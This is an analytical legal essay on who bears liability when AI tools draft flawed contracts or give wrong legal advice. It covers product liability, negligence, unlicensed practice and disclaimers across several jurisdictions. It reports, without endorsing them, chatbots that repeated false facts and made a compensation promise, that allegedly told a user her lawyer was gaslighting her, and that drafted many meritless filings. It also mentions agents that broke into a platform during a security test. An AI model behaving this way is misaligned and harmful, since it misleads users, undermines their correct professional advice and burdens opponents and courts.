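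Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams refused to dismiss that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. A user with a bad contract might also ask the model why it drafted a clause that way, but the answer would be weak evidence because a model can invent explanations, just as it can invent cases.

### The economic loss rule

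Even if a court decided that the model is a product, the design firm would probably still lose in the United States, because strict product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss.

The reasoning goes back to *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), in which a man bought a truck for his haulage business and found that it bounced violently. The California Supreme Court upheld his award because the manufacturer had given him a warranty. But Chief Justice Roger Traynor wrote that strict liability alone would not have covered the buyer's lost profits. In Traynor's view, a manufacturer has to make its products safe but does not have to guarantee how well they will perform in a customer's business unless it agrees to.

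The US Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning for maritime law in *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines on four oil tankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The court rejected their claims because buyers can negotiate for a warranty or pay less for a product without one. Most states apply a similar rule, though they disagree about its exceptions.

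A badly drafted cap causes no physical injury or property damage. The firm lost $360,000 because a product did not work properly, and Traynor left that kind of loss to contract law. A user who buys directly from the developer can bring a contract claim, subject to the developer's terms, but the design firm can't because it did not buy from the developer.

In Florida, treating a model as a product could even weaken a user's claim. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), the owners of a tower block said their insurance broker had left them underinsured before two hurricanes. The Florida Supreme Court let them sue the broker in tort and limited the economic loss rule to product liability. The rule therefore applies if a user persuades the court that a model is a product. A user who describes the model as a service avoids the rule but still has to show that the developer owed a duty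 of care and breached it.

The usual way around the rule is a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires the developer to have meant to guide a limited group that includes the user. The developer of a general chatbot can argue that it had no group in mind narrower than the public. That argument is less convincing if the developer sells a special edition to lawyers. Some claimants rely on other grounds. Nippon Life, for example, accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license.

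### The EU directive and the British Act

The EU has settled the status of software by legislation. Its *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on defective products, number 2024/2853, defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A 1985 directive still governs older products, but an older product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including by a software update.

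Several provisions would help someone injured by an AI system. Manufacturers cannot exclude or cap their liability by contract, and a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, and the court must then presume the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

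None of this helps the design firm, because only natural persons can claim. Article 6 also limits compensation to three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under the preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The daughter who loses an inheritance through an invalid will is a natural person, but her loss is not property damage because she never received the inheritance.

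The directive also defines a defect as a lack of safety and expressly excludes unfitness for use. A cap on the wrong kind of loss is useless to the firm, but it is not unsafe in this sense.

Even an injured user may struggle to bring a claim over an AI's answer, because the directive says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already held this in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that a chatbot's legal advice is also information. The claimant would reply that the model is software and that running it caused the harm.

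A clearer case would be an AI assistant that deletes someone's only family photographs while filing papers for a tenancy dispute, because the software would have destroyed private data.

The directive bars member states from extending its strict liability to other kinds of loss, but it does not affect their contract and negligence law. A French user who suffers a financial loss can therefore still sue a developer for fault under national law.

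In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the 1985 directive and generally covers AI only inside a physical product, such as a car. It compensates for death, injury and more than £275 of damage to private property. A&O Shearman notes that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review the position of pure software. Adding software to the Act would not help the design firm unless Parliament also added financial loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's conclusion that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when the Act does not apply and nobody is at fault or has promised otherwise.

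### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has directly addressed a developer's liability for a wrong answer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang, whose younger sibling was applying to university, asked a general-purpose chatbot about one university. The answer described a campus that did not exist. Liang disputed it, but the chatbot repeated the error. Its replies also included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, and a statement that he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The answer changed only after he entered the university's official admissions information. He sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

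The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. The dismissal probably came by late December 2025, since CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a court announcement of 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, however, dates the dismissal to January 2026.

The promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind anyone. An AI is not a legal person, so it could not make the promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to offer compensation and had not indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. The court also thought it unreasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.

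The court then held that the chatbot was a service, so the user had to prove fault. Huanqiu's *全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the court's four reasons: generative AI has no specific, fixed use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality; its text is not usually highly dangerous; developers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates; and strict liability might burden developers unduly and hold back the industry.

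The first reason does not apply to a dedicated contract generator, which has one purpose and whose clauses researchers already grade. The third is also debatable. If a developer cannot control what its model writes, that may be a reason to make the developer carry the risk, since users have even less control.

On fault, the court began from the nature of the loss. Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking facts and pursuing his claim. This was purely financial, so causing it was not unlawful unless the developer had broken a duty of care. The court described three such duties:

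- to review strictly for toxic, harmful or illegal content;
- to tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where major interests are at stake;
- to use the industry's normal methods of improving accuracy.

The developer had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures were reasonable care. According to CTILS, the court said it was not technically feasible for the developer to check every answer for accuracy, though it would demand more from services in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

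Liang also had no evidence of any loss. He had spotted the mistake himself, and the court found that it had not materially influenced the decision about where to apply.

That last finding limits how far the case applies to contracts. Liang would have lost in almost any jurisdiction, while the design firm can show a $360,000 bill. Under the Hangzhou approach, the firm's claim would depend on whether the developer had taken enough care, and in particular on whether the interests at stake in drafting a commercial contract are large enough to require a specific warning. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* that courts should consider how the content might affect users' rights.

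The duty to match normal industry methods is also fairly easy to meet. If every developer skips a cheap and useful check, none of them breaches the duty, whereas the American judge in *The T.J. Hooper* was willing to find a whole industry careless.

### How far an English developer's duty extends

The UKJT is more willing to impose a duty of care on the maker of a narrow application than on a foundation model developer, which builds a general-purpose model for others to adapt. It thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman explains that a model can have so many uses that it may be difficult to show that a particular one was foreseeable.

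For legal work, that difficulty looks small. Millions of people ask chatbots legal questions, developers compete on legal benchmarks, and OpenAI has a version of its model for lawyers. A developer can hardly claim it did not foresee someone using its model to draft a liability cap. A developer that sells a legal edition is also much more like the maker of a narrow application.

The developer's better argument is that foreseeing the loss is not enough to make it liable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, summarising the earlier draft, notes that English law usually requires a special relationship and an assumption of responsibility for negligence claims over economic loss. The design firm has never dealt with the developer and may not know whose model the service uses. The developer can also argue that it relied on the service to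 test the model on contracts before selling any.

The developer would probably not be liable for negligent misstatement either. The drafters think a court is unlikely to regard a developer as making statements to a chatbot's users, and would look instead at the business that deployed it. This reasoning is weaker when someone asks ChatGPT directly, because no other business is involved. The Munich court treated Google's summaries as Google's own words, but it was protecting the reputation of two companies, not compensating a reader who had relied on the summaries.

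The drafters suggest that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman's lawyers see an obvious danger that this will discourage updates. They think other considerations probably outweigh that danger, because failing to fix a known fault makes harm more likely and could itself be careless if the developer turns out to owe a duty anyway.

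### Autonomy and causation

Under the statement, developers are more likely to be liable when an AI acts without supervision. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the drafters' view that a developer or deployer would be "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If an AI agent negotiated and accepted the design firm's contract overnight, no employee would have had a chance to catch the bad cap, so the developer could not blame anyone for failing to read the contract.

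Freshfields presents that passage as part of the statement's discussion of causation, which concerns whether a later event breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the loss. A criminal's decision to stab someone normally breaks the link to the knife's manufacturer. According to the statement, an AI's own action usually will not break the link to its developer. A firm suing the developer would still need to establish a duty of care that covers financial loss.

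Claimants normally have to prove that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. English courts relax this test in some cases. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed a lung disease from breathing dust, and his employer was at fault for only part of that dust. The employer was liable because that part had materially contributed to the disease. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT, in its final statement, saw no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to harm from AI.

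Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) distinguishes that rule from a more generous one based on increasing a risk. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed an asbestos-related cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and science could not show which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended this rule beyond personal injury, though A&O Shearman says the UKJT acknowledges arguments that they should.

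Neither exception is likely to matter much for a single bad clause, because it is clear which words cost the firm money. Material contribution could be more useful if several systems worked on the contract and their errors together caused one loss. The firm would still have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the loss, not merely that it made a loss more likely.

Even if the developer owes the firm nothing, it may still be liable to the contract service under their contract. A&O Shearman calls businesses in the service's position the "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from the developer. If the service pays the firm $216,000 for its lost chance but can recover only $20,000 in fees under its agreement with the developer, it bears the other $196,000.

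## Unlicensed legal practice as a ground of liability

Every American state reserves the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and AI models have no law licences. Someone who loses money through an AI-drafted contract or will can therefore argue that the company behind the model was practising law without a licence. That argument does not depend on whether the model counts as a product, a service or speech.

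### A notary's invalid will

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958). John Maroevich wanted to leave everything to his sister, Vinka Biakanja. Thomas Irving, a notary public, prepared the will and put his seal on it. A lawyer who phoned Irving testified that Irving had told him a will with a notary's seal needed no witnesses. Two witnesses did sign later, but neither had seen Maroevich sign. The will was invalid, and Biakanja received only an eighth of the estate under the rules for people who die without one.

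Although Biakanja had no contract with Irving and her loss was purely financial, the court upheld a judgment for the seven-eighths of the estate she had missed out on. It considered whether the work was for her benefit, how foreseeable and certain her loss was, how directly Irving had caused it, how blameworthy he was, and whether liability would prevent future harm. Drafting the will without a law licence was a crime in California, which made his conduct more blameworthy. The court also wanted to discourage such conduct, and only Biakanja had suffered a loss to sue over.

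A lower appeal court had held that Biakanja could recover because Irving had broken the licensing statute, according to *Attorney and Client* (1958), a note on that ruling. The Supreme Court later treated the breach only as one reason to impose a duty of care, and held Irving liable because he had also been negligent.

The daughter whose father's AI-written will lacked a witness could make much the same argument against a document company in California. The will names her, so the company could foresee that she would lose if the will failed. As in England, the company would reply that it never supervised the signing.

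### What a breach adds to a damages claim

Most licensing laws provide for criminal penalties, contempt of court or an injunction rather than compensation, and they usually leave enforcement to prosecutors, courts or the bar. A claimant who wants damages normally has to combine the breach with another claim, such as negligence.

Practicing law without a license can raise the standard of care. In *Bowers v. Transamerica Title* (1983), a closing agent prepared papers for a property sale that left the sellers with an unsecured promissory note, and the buyer defaulted. The Washington Supreme Court held the agent to the standard of a lawyer because it had done a lawyer's work. By that reasoning, if the design firm's contract service counted as legal practice, it would have to draft as carefully as a lawyer, even if its product was cheap.

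New York's highest court was more sceptical in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient said a chiropractor with no medical licence had left her paralysed. The trial judge had let the jury treat the missing licence as evidence of negligence. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, reasoning that only a lack of skill, and not the missing licence itself, could have injured the patient. New York later changed the rule for medicine by statute. The reasoning is still a good answer to a claim over an AI's contract, especially now that some tools do about as well as lawyers in drafting tests, because a missing licence does not show that anyone was careless about a particular clause.

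Some states give customers a separate remedy. Missouri lets people who paid for unlicensed legal work sue for three times what they paid, without proving that the work was bad. If the design firm had paid $200 for its contract, it would get $600 toward a loss of $360,000, and the user of a free chatbot would get nothing. The drafter's breach of a licensing law also generally does not release the firm from the contract it signed with its client.

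This ground of liability hardly exists in England. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and preparing some documents about land, so anyone may charge for drafting a will or an ordinary contract. China's Lawyers Law bars unlicensed people from calling themselves lawyers and, with exceptions, from representing others in litigation, but does not reserve all legal advice for lawyers. German law is closer to the American approach.

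### Books, forms and software

American definitions of legal practice are very broad. In Illinois they include preparing "legal instruments of all kinds" and giving clients any advice connected with the law. Read literally, these could stop a publisher from selling a book of sample leases, so courts have distinguished between legal information for the public, which anyone can provide, and advice on a particular person's situation. For example, a website can explain what indirect loss means, but telling the design firm that its cap will protect it on a $40,000 job is advice.

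In the 1960s New York lawyers tried to suppress Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a popular book of forms and instructions for passing on property without a lawyer. Thomson Reuters' *UPL in the age of AI* presents the dispute as one of several in which lawyers used licensing rules against competitors. New York's highest court ruled for Dacey in 1967 because he had no personal contact or relationship of trust with his readers.

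Texas was stricter. In 1992 an appeal court there held that a self-help manual on wills was unlicensed practice. The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee then sued Parsons Technology, which sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. As PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc* describes, the program asked users questions, chose a form based on their answers and produced a customised document. It also displayed a notice advising them to consult a lawyer. In January 1999 a federal judge held that this was the practice of law, even without personal contact, and banned the program's sale in Texas.

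The Texas legislature reversed that result within months. Its new exemption covers software and similar products that "clearly and conspicuously state" that they do not replace a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit lifted the ban in June 1999 because of the new law (*The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*). TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases* still lists the exemption, which extends to products supplied through a website.

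The exemption depends on the notice, not the quality of the software. A provider whose contract generator nearly always drafts caps correctly can still break the law by omitting the notice. But the exemption only takes the product outside the definition of legal practice, so if the design firm were in Texas, it could still sue the contract service for negligence or breach of contract.

In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri sued to recover their fees. They had answered questions online, LegalZoom's software had put the answers into a template, and an employee had checked the document for things like spelling and consistent names. The federal judge accepted that anyone could sell blank forms with general instructions. But LegalZoom's customers received a finished document, and the company's staff had both programmed the legal rules and reviewed the result, so she refused to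 rule for the company without a trial. LegalZoom settled before a jury could decide whether it had practiced law without a license.

The German Federal Court of Justice took a different view of a similar product in September 2021. The Hamburg bar association had sued the publisher Wolters Kluwer over Smartlaw, which uses customers' answers to set questions to assemble a contract from prewritten clauses. German law restricts work on another person's specific affairs if it requires a legal assessment of the individual case. The court held that Smartlaw involved no such assessment. The publisher had written the clauses for typical situations, and the software did not account for anything unusual about a customer's circumstances. The judges compared Smartlaw to a book of sample contracts and thought customers would not expect more from it.

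A ruling against Smartlaw could have helped German customers with defective contracts. German courts treat the restriction on unlicensed legal practice as a law that protects individuals, and breaking such a law can make someone liable even for purely financial loss.

### Chatbots that discuss the user's own facts

The reasoning in *Smartlaw* does not fit a language model well. If the design firm describes its job and asks a model for a cap, the model generates a clause from what the firm typed, not from one the developer wrote beforehand. Its output can also include questions about the client, warnings about a risk or a recommendation for a different term. If a person did this, it would be a legal assessment of an individual case.

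The German judges also considered what customers expect, and people who describe their own dispute to a chatbot expect an answer about that dispute. This weakens the argument a developer could make that the model only predicts words and doesn't assess anything.

The closest American precedent may be *In re Reynoso* (2007), which concerned a bankruptcy website. Customers entered their debts and property, and the program placed them on the bankruptcy forms and selected which property to protect from creditors. The site advertised the program as an expert system that knew the law. The Ninth Circuit held that the site's operator had practised law without a licence in California because the program, though automated, gave customers personal advice.

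*Janson* is more helpful to developers because LegalZoom's employees reviewed each document, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads a contract before ChatGPT shows it to the user. It would be odd, though, if a company could avoid the licensing laws by removing the only human check. *Reynoso* avoids that result because its reasoning is based on what the program does for the customer.

A chatbot with a prominent notice seems to fall within the wording of the Texas exemption, no matter how personal its advice is. The exemption has no exception for interactive products, and the program that prompted it was interactive. Both facts would weaken an argument by the committee that the legislature had packaged software in mind and that a conversational system is different.

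### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A federal court in Chicago is considering whether a chatbot's developer can be liable for unlicensed legal practice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI there on 4 March. The account below is Nippon Life's, and OpenAI disputes part of it. No court has tested it.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims connected with the policy in exchange for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

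A year later she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she wanted to challenge the settlement. Probst replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and began using ChatGPT for legal help, asking it how to undo the settlement.

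ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, saying her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

By then Dela Torre had filed another lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon counts 30 more filings in the first case and nearly 60 motions and requests in the second, and says ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of them. They included a subpoena in a case already closed and a demand that Nippon's injured lawyer prove his medical condition. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision, but the citation leads to unrelated cases. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide an arbitration case of that name in 2011.

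Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practised law without a licence. It seeks $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

For the interference claim, Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. In its complaint, Nippon relies on what she told ChatGPT. It mentions automated monitoring and human reviewers at OpenAI but does not identify anyone who read her conversations. Nippon also alleges that she wanted to reopen the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about it, which makes it harder to show that ChatGPT gave her the idea. Nippon has better evidence that ChatGPT made the filings possible, since Dela Torre had no legal training and said she had trouble using her hands.

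OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her cases could deal with any bad arguments. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference and aiding claims require.

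*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) accuses OpenAI of taking conflicting positions, because its brief says ChatGPT has no knowledge or intent but also praises it for improving access to justice. These positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a law book has no knowledge or intent either and can still help people represent themselves. Unlike a book, however, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

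Nippon replied that OpenAI's own state of mind matters because OpenAI is the defendant. It said OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. It also cited legal scholars who argue that AI agents show signs the law associates with intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the result.

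Nippon later pointed to a report in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. The report is weak evidence about Dela Torre's conversations, because she was using a consumer chatbot in 2025 and the agents were newer systems in a security test. Even if a model can pursue a goal, Nippon still has to explain why the law should treat that goal as OpenAI's.

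The licensing claim depends less on intent, but Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute. It relies on the nineteenth-century Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a person. Kalish points to another Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which has forbidden corporations to provide legal services to customers since 1917. Nippon did not plead it. A claim under that act would focus on OpenAI, which is a corporation, but the court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers were legal services.

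Nippon also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI did not ban users from seeking tailored legal advice until October 2025, and treats this as proof that the company had tolerated such use before. Under American evidence rules, a claimant generally cannot use a later precaution to prove earlier fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to take precautions.

Nippon also faces the difficulty that it was Dela Torre's opponent. The will was meant to benefit Biakanja, whereas Dela Torre's filings were directed against Nippon. If a licensed lawyer had written the same motions, Nippon could have asked the court to punish the lawyer, but it generally could not have sued for malpractice. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), an early Attorney Act case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court said that the act protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". On that view, the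 act exists to protect people like Dela Torre. Nippon can reply that licensing also protects the courts and everyone who has to answer a hopeless claim.

In a similar Illinois case in 2023, a federal judge dismissed a law firm's claim that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. Nippon can at least cite its legal bills as harm.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about a badly designed product. That theory would avoid the dispute over who counts as a person practising law, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle because Nippon lost only money. OpenAI's motion was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

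In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy made a comparable claim about medicine. They say ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Their position is closer to Biakanja's than Nippon's is, and the economic loss rule is not an obstacle because their daughter died.

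### Protecting the public or cutting off help

Supporters of such claims argue that people who need a lawyer have trouble judging legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI-written documents can look sophisticated but contain significant errors. A licensed lawyer has training and owes duties to both the court and the client. Dela Torre's experience supports this argument. Probst correctly told her that the case was over, but if Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust him and then drafted a motion that failed.

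Other people also bear the cost. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. A court can penalise someone who files dozens of hopeless motions, but if the filer cannot pay, the penalty does little for an opponent with $300,000 in legal costs.

The main objection to holding developers liable for unlicensed practice is that many people have no other source of legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A developer that risked punitive damages for answering a tenant's question about her own eviction might program its model to refuse. That would do less harm to a company facing eviction, which could still ask its lawyers.

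Licensing rules have caused similar problems for human volunteers. In *Upsolve v. James*, a nonprofit wanted nonlawyers to give New Yorkers free advice on answering debt-collection lawsuits. A federal judge held in 2022 that stopping them probably violated the First Amendment. In 2025 an appeals court set aside that order and told the judge to apply a test that is easier for the state to meet. An AI developer could raise the same free speech defence, but Upsolve's advice concerned a single official form, and the developer would find it harder to show that its own advice is so limited.

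The objection based on access is strongest when the advice is good. A licensing law forbids correct advice as well as incorrect advice, so a developer breaks it however thoroughly it tests its model. A negligence claim makes a company pay only for careless work that causes a loss, which gives it a reason to improve its product. Licensing makes more sense as a ground of liability where courts use it as they did in *Biakanja*, to help a person already harmed by careless work. A claim like Nippon's is harder to defend on that basis, because it would let an opponent seek to cut off all of a user's legal help, including help with arguments that might succeed.

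## Disclaimers, warnings and liability caps

The sums so far for the contract service assume that its terms do not exclude or limit the design firm's claim. Lawyers have little power to disclaim liability for their mistakes, but AI suppliers have much more, and they use it. Their terms usually combine five devices with different legal effects, though people tend to call them all "the disclaimer".

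### Five devices

A warning that output may be wrong changes the facts on which liability depends, but does not itself cancel any liability. A user who has read it will find it harder to prove reasonable reliance, and a court may put more of the blame on a user who ignored it. A warning can count against someone who never accepted any terms, if they saw it or should have seen it. It can also hurt the supplier, as evidence that the supplier knew about the errors.

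Suppliers state that the output is "not legal advice" to deny that they took on a lawyer's responsibilities and, in Texas, to stay outside the definition of legal practice. Courts also look at what the product does. The disclaimer gives a supplier little protection if its program asks about a customer's dispute and then recommends a clause.

When a supplier's terms ban certain uses, the user promises not to use the product in those ways. OpenAI's policies came to bar "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A user who breaks a ban can lose their account, and the supplier can argue that it never agreed to provide the product for that use. That argument is weak if the product still answers requests the terms prohibit. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI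 Updates Usage Policies* points out that people could still ask for legal advice after the change, and describes the new wording as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

An exclusion or cap removes or limits what a supplier has to pay when it is liable. Legislation controls this device more closely than the other four.

Under an indemnity, the user promises to cover the supplier's costs if someone else sues the supplier over the user's activities. In practice, the supplier can recover no more than the user can afford to pay.

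### People outside the contract

Disclaimers, warnings and liability caps do not normally bind an outsider, because two people cannot give up a third person's rights by agreement. Nippon Life never accepted OpenAI's terms to use ChatGPT in its dispute with Dela Torre, so a cap that she accepted does not limit Nippon's claim against OpenAI. An indemnity from her would not stop Nippon from suing either. It would only let OpenAI recover the cost from her, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

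A disclaimer or liability cap can sometimes limit claims by people who never agreed to it. The bank's disclaimer in *Hedley Byrne* worked without a contract because it came with the reference itself. In *White v Jones*, Lord Goff thought a solicitor's duty to beneficiaries was subject to any limit on liability agreed with the client. If a daughter in England loses a house because her father's will fails, a document company could argue that a cap he accepted online applies to her too.

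A developer may also benefit from terms it did not write. OpenAI's terms extend their protection to its suppliers, and a contract service's terms can do the same for the developer of its model. If the design firm then sued the developer in negligence, the developer could try to rely on the service's liability cap. English law has allowed this since 1999, as long as the contract identifies the developer by name or description.

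### What the main suppliers' terms provide

Under OpenAI's American terms, effective 1 January 2026, users must not treat output as "a substitute for professional advice" and must check it before using it. Users also must not use output about a person to make important decisions about that person, for example on housing, credit or legal matters. Read literally, this could cover a landlord who asks ChatGPT whether to evict a named tenant.

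Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October, warn American users not to rely on output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. The terms themselves forbid relying on Claude for investment advice but have no similar ban for legal work. Google (2026) is blunter in its American terms of 30 July, which tell users "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial, or other professional advice" unless the extra terms for a particular service allow it.

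OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences. If a firm's agent accepted a bad contract overnight, the firm could therefore expect OpenAI to blame the firm's supervision.

The three companies' American caps are all small. The table shows each cap for someone who used a free account and for someone who had paid $20 a month for a year.

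| Terms | Cap (whichever is greater) | Free user | Paying user | Who must indemnify the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments or $100 | $100 | $240 | Businesses and organisations |
| Anthropic | 6 months' payments or $100 | $100 | $120 | Every user |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200 | $200 | $240 | Businesses, for unlawful use or breach of the terms |

If the design firm had used one of these accounts instead of the contract service to draft its contract, it could expect to recover at most $240 of its $360,000 loss under the caps.

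To recover anything, the firm would also have to prove a breach of contract or of a duty of care. Anthropic's terms exclude even direct damages, so the cap matters only if a court refuses to apply that exclusion. OpenAI and Google exclude indirect loss, and either could argue that the $360,000 is indirect because it arose under the firm's separate contract with its client. Whether the firm gets its $240 could therefore depend on the distinction between direct and indirect loss, which the AI also got wrong in the firm's contract.

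OpenAI's terms also send most disputes to arbitration and bar class actions. Users can still bring a small claim in court or opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240.

### Limits in England and the EU

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects English businesses as well as individuals. A supplier that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach of contract, or for negligence that causes financial loss, only if the limit is reasonable. The supplier has to prove that it is. When judging a cap, the court considers what resources the supplier could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance.

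In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council bought software to help it set a local tax. The software overstated the number of people who would pay, so the council set the tax too low. The supplier's terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the courts refused to apply the cap, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a customer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system, but the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price paid because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract.

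The design firm's position is closer to the council's, since it clicked to accept terms it could not change. The contract service would reply that it charged very little and that the firm could have hired a lawyer. If the cap is unreasonable, the firm can claim its full loss, because English courts do not substitute a reasonable figure. A supplier that sets its cap at $100 is therefore more likely to end up with no cap than one that sets it at $50,000.

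The Act also applies to notices that are not part of a contract. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. He failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support, and it later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable. The judges considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have got other advice, how difficult the task was, and which side could better bear the loss.

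A court could ask the same questions about a notice beside a chatbot. Many people ask a chatbot about law because they cannot afford a lawyer, which makes the notice look less reasonable. But many chatbot users pay nothing, unlike the buyer in *Smith*, who had paid for the valuation.

A British business may lose the Act's protection if it agrees to a contract governed by foreign law. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, give business users the same liability cap as the American terms and apply California law. The 1977 Act overrides such a choice of law only if the supplier appears to have made it wholly or mainly to escape the Act. An American company has a more ordinary reason to choose the law of its home state.

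Consumers are better protected. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service cannot exclude its duty of reasonable care or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid, and any higher cap must be fair. A business that supplies paid digital content cannot exclude or limit its liability for failing to meet the main quality standards. Businesses cannot avoid the fairness rules by choosing foreign law if the contract has a close connection with the UK. In its European terms, OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care" and sets no monetary cap on its liability.

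The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers consumer terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Such a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Courts generally cannot review the fairness of a plainly worded term that defines the main subject of the contract. A supplier might therefore argue that "this is not legal advice" describes what it sells, but it could not defend a liability cap this way.

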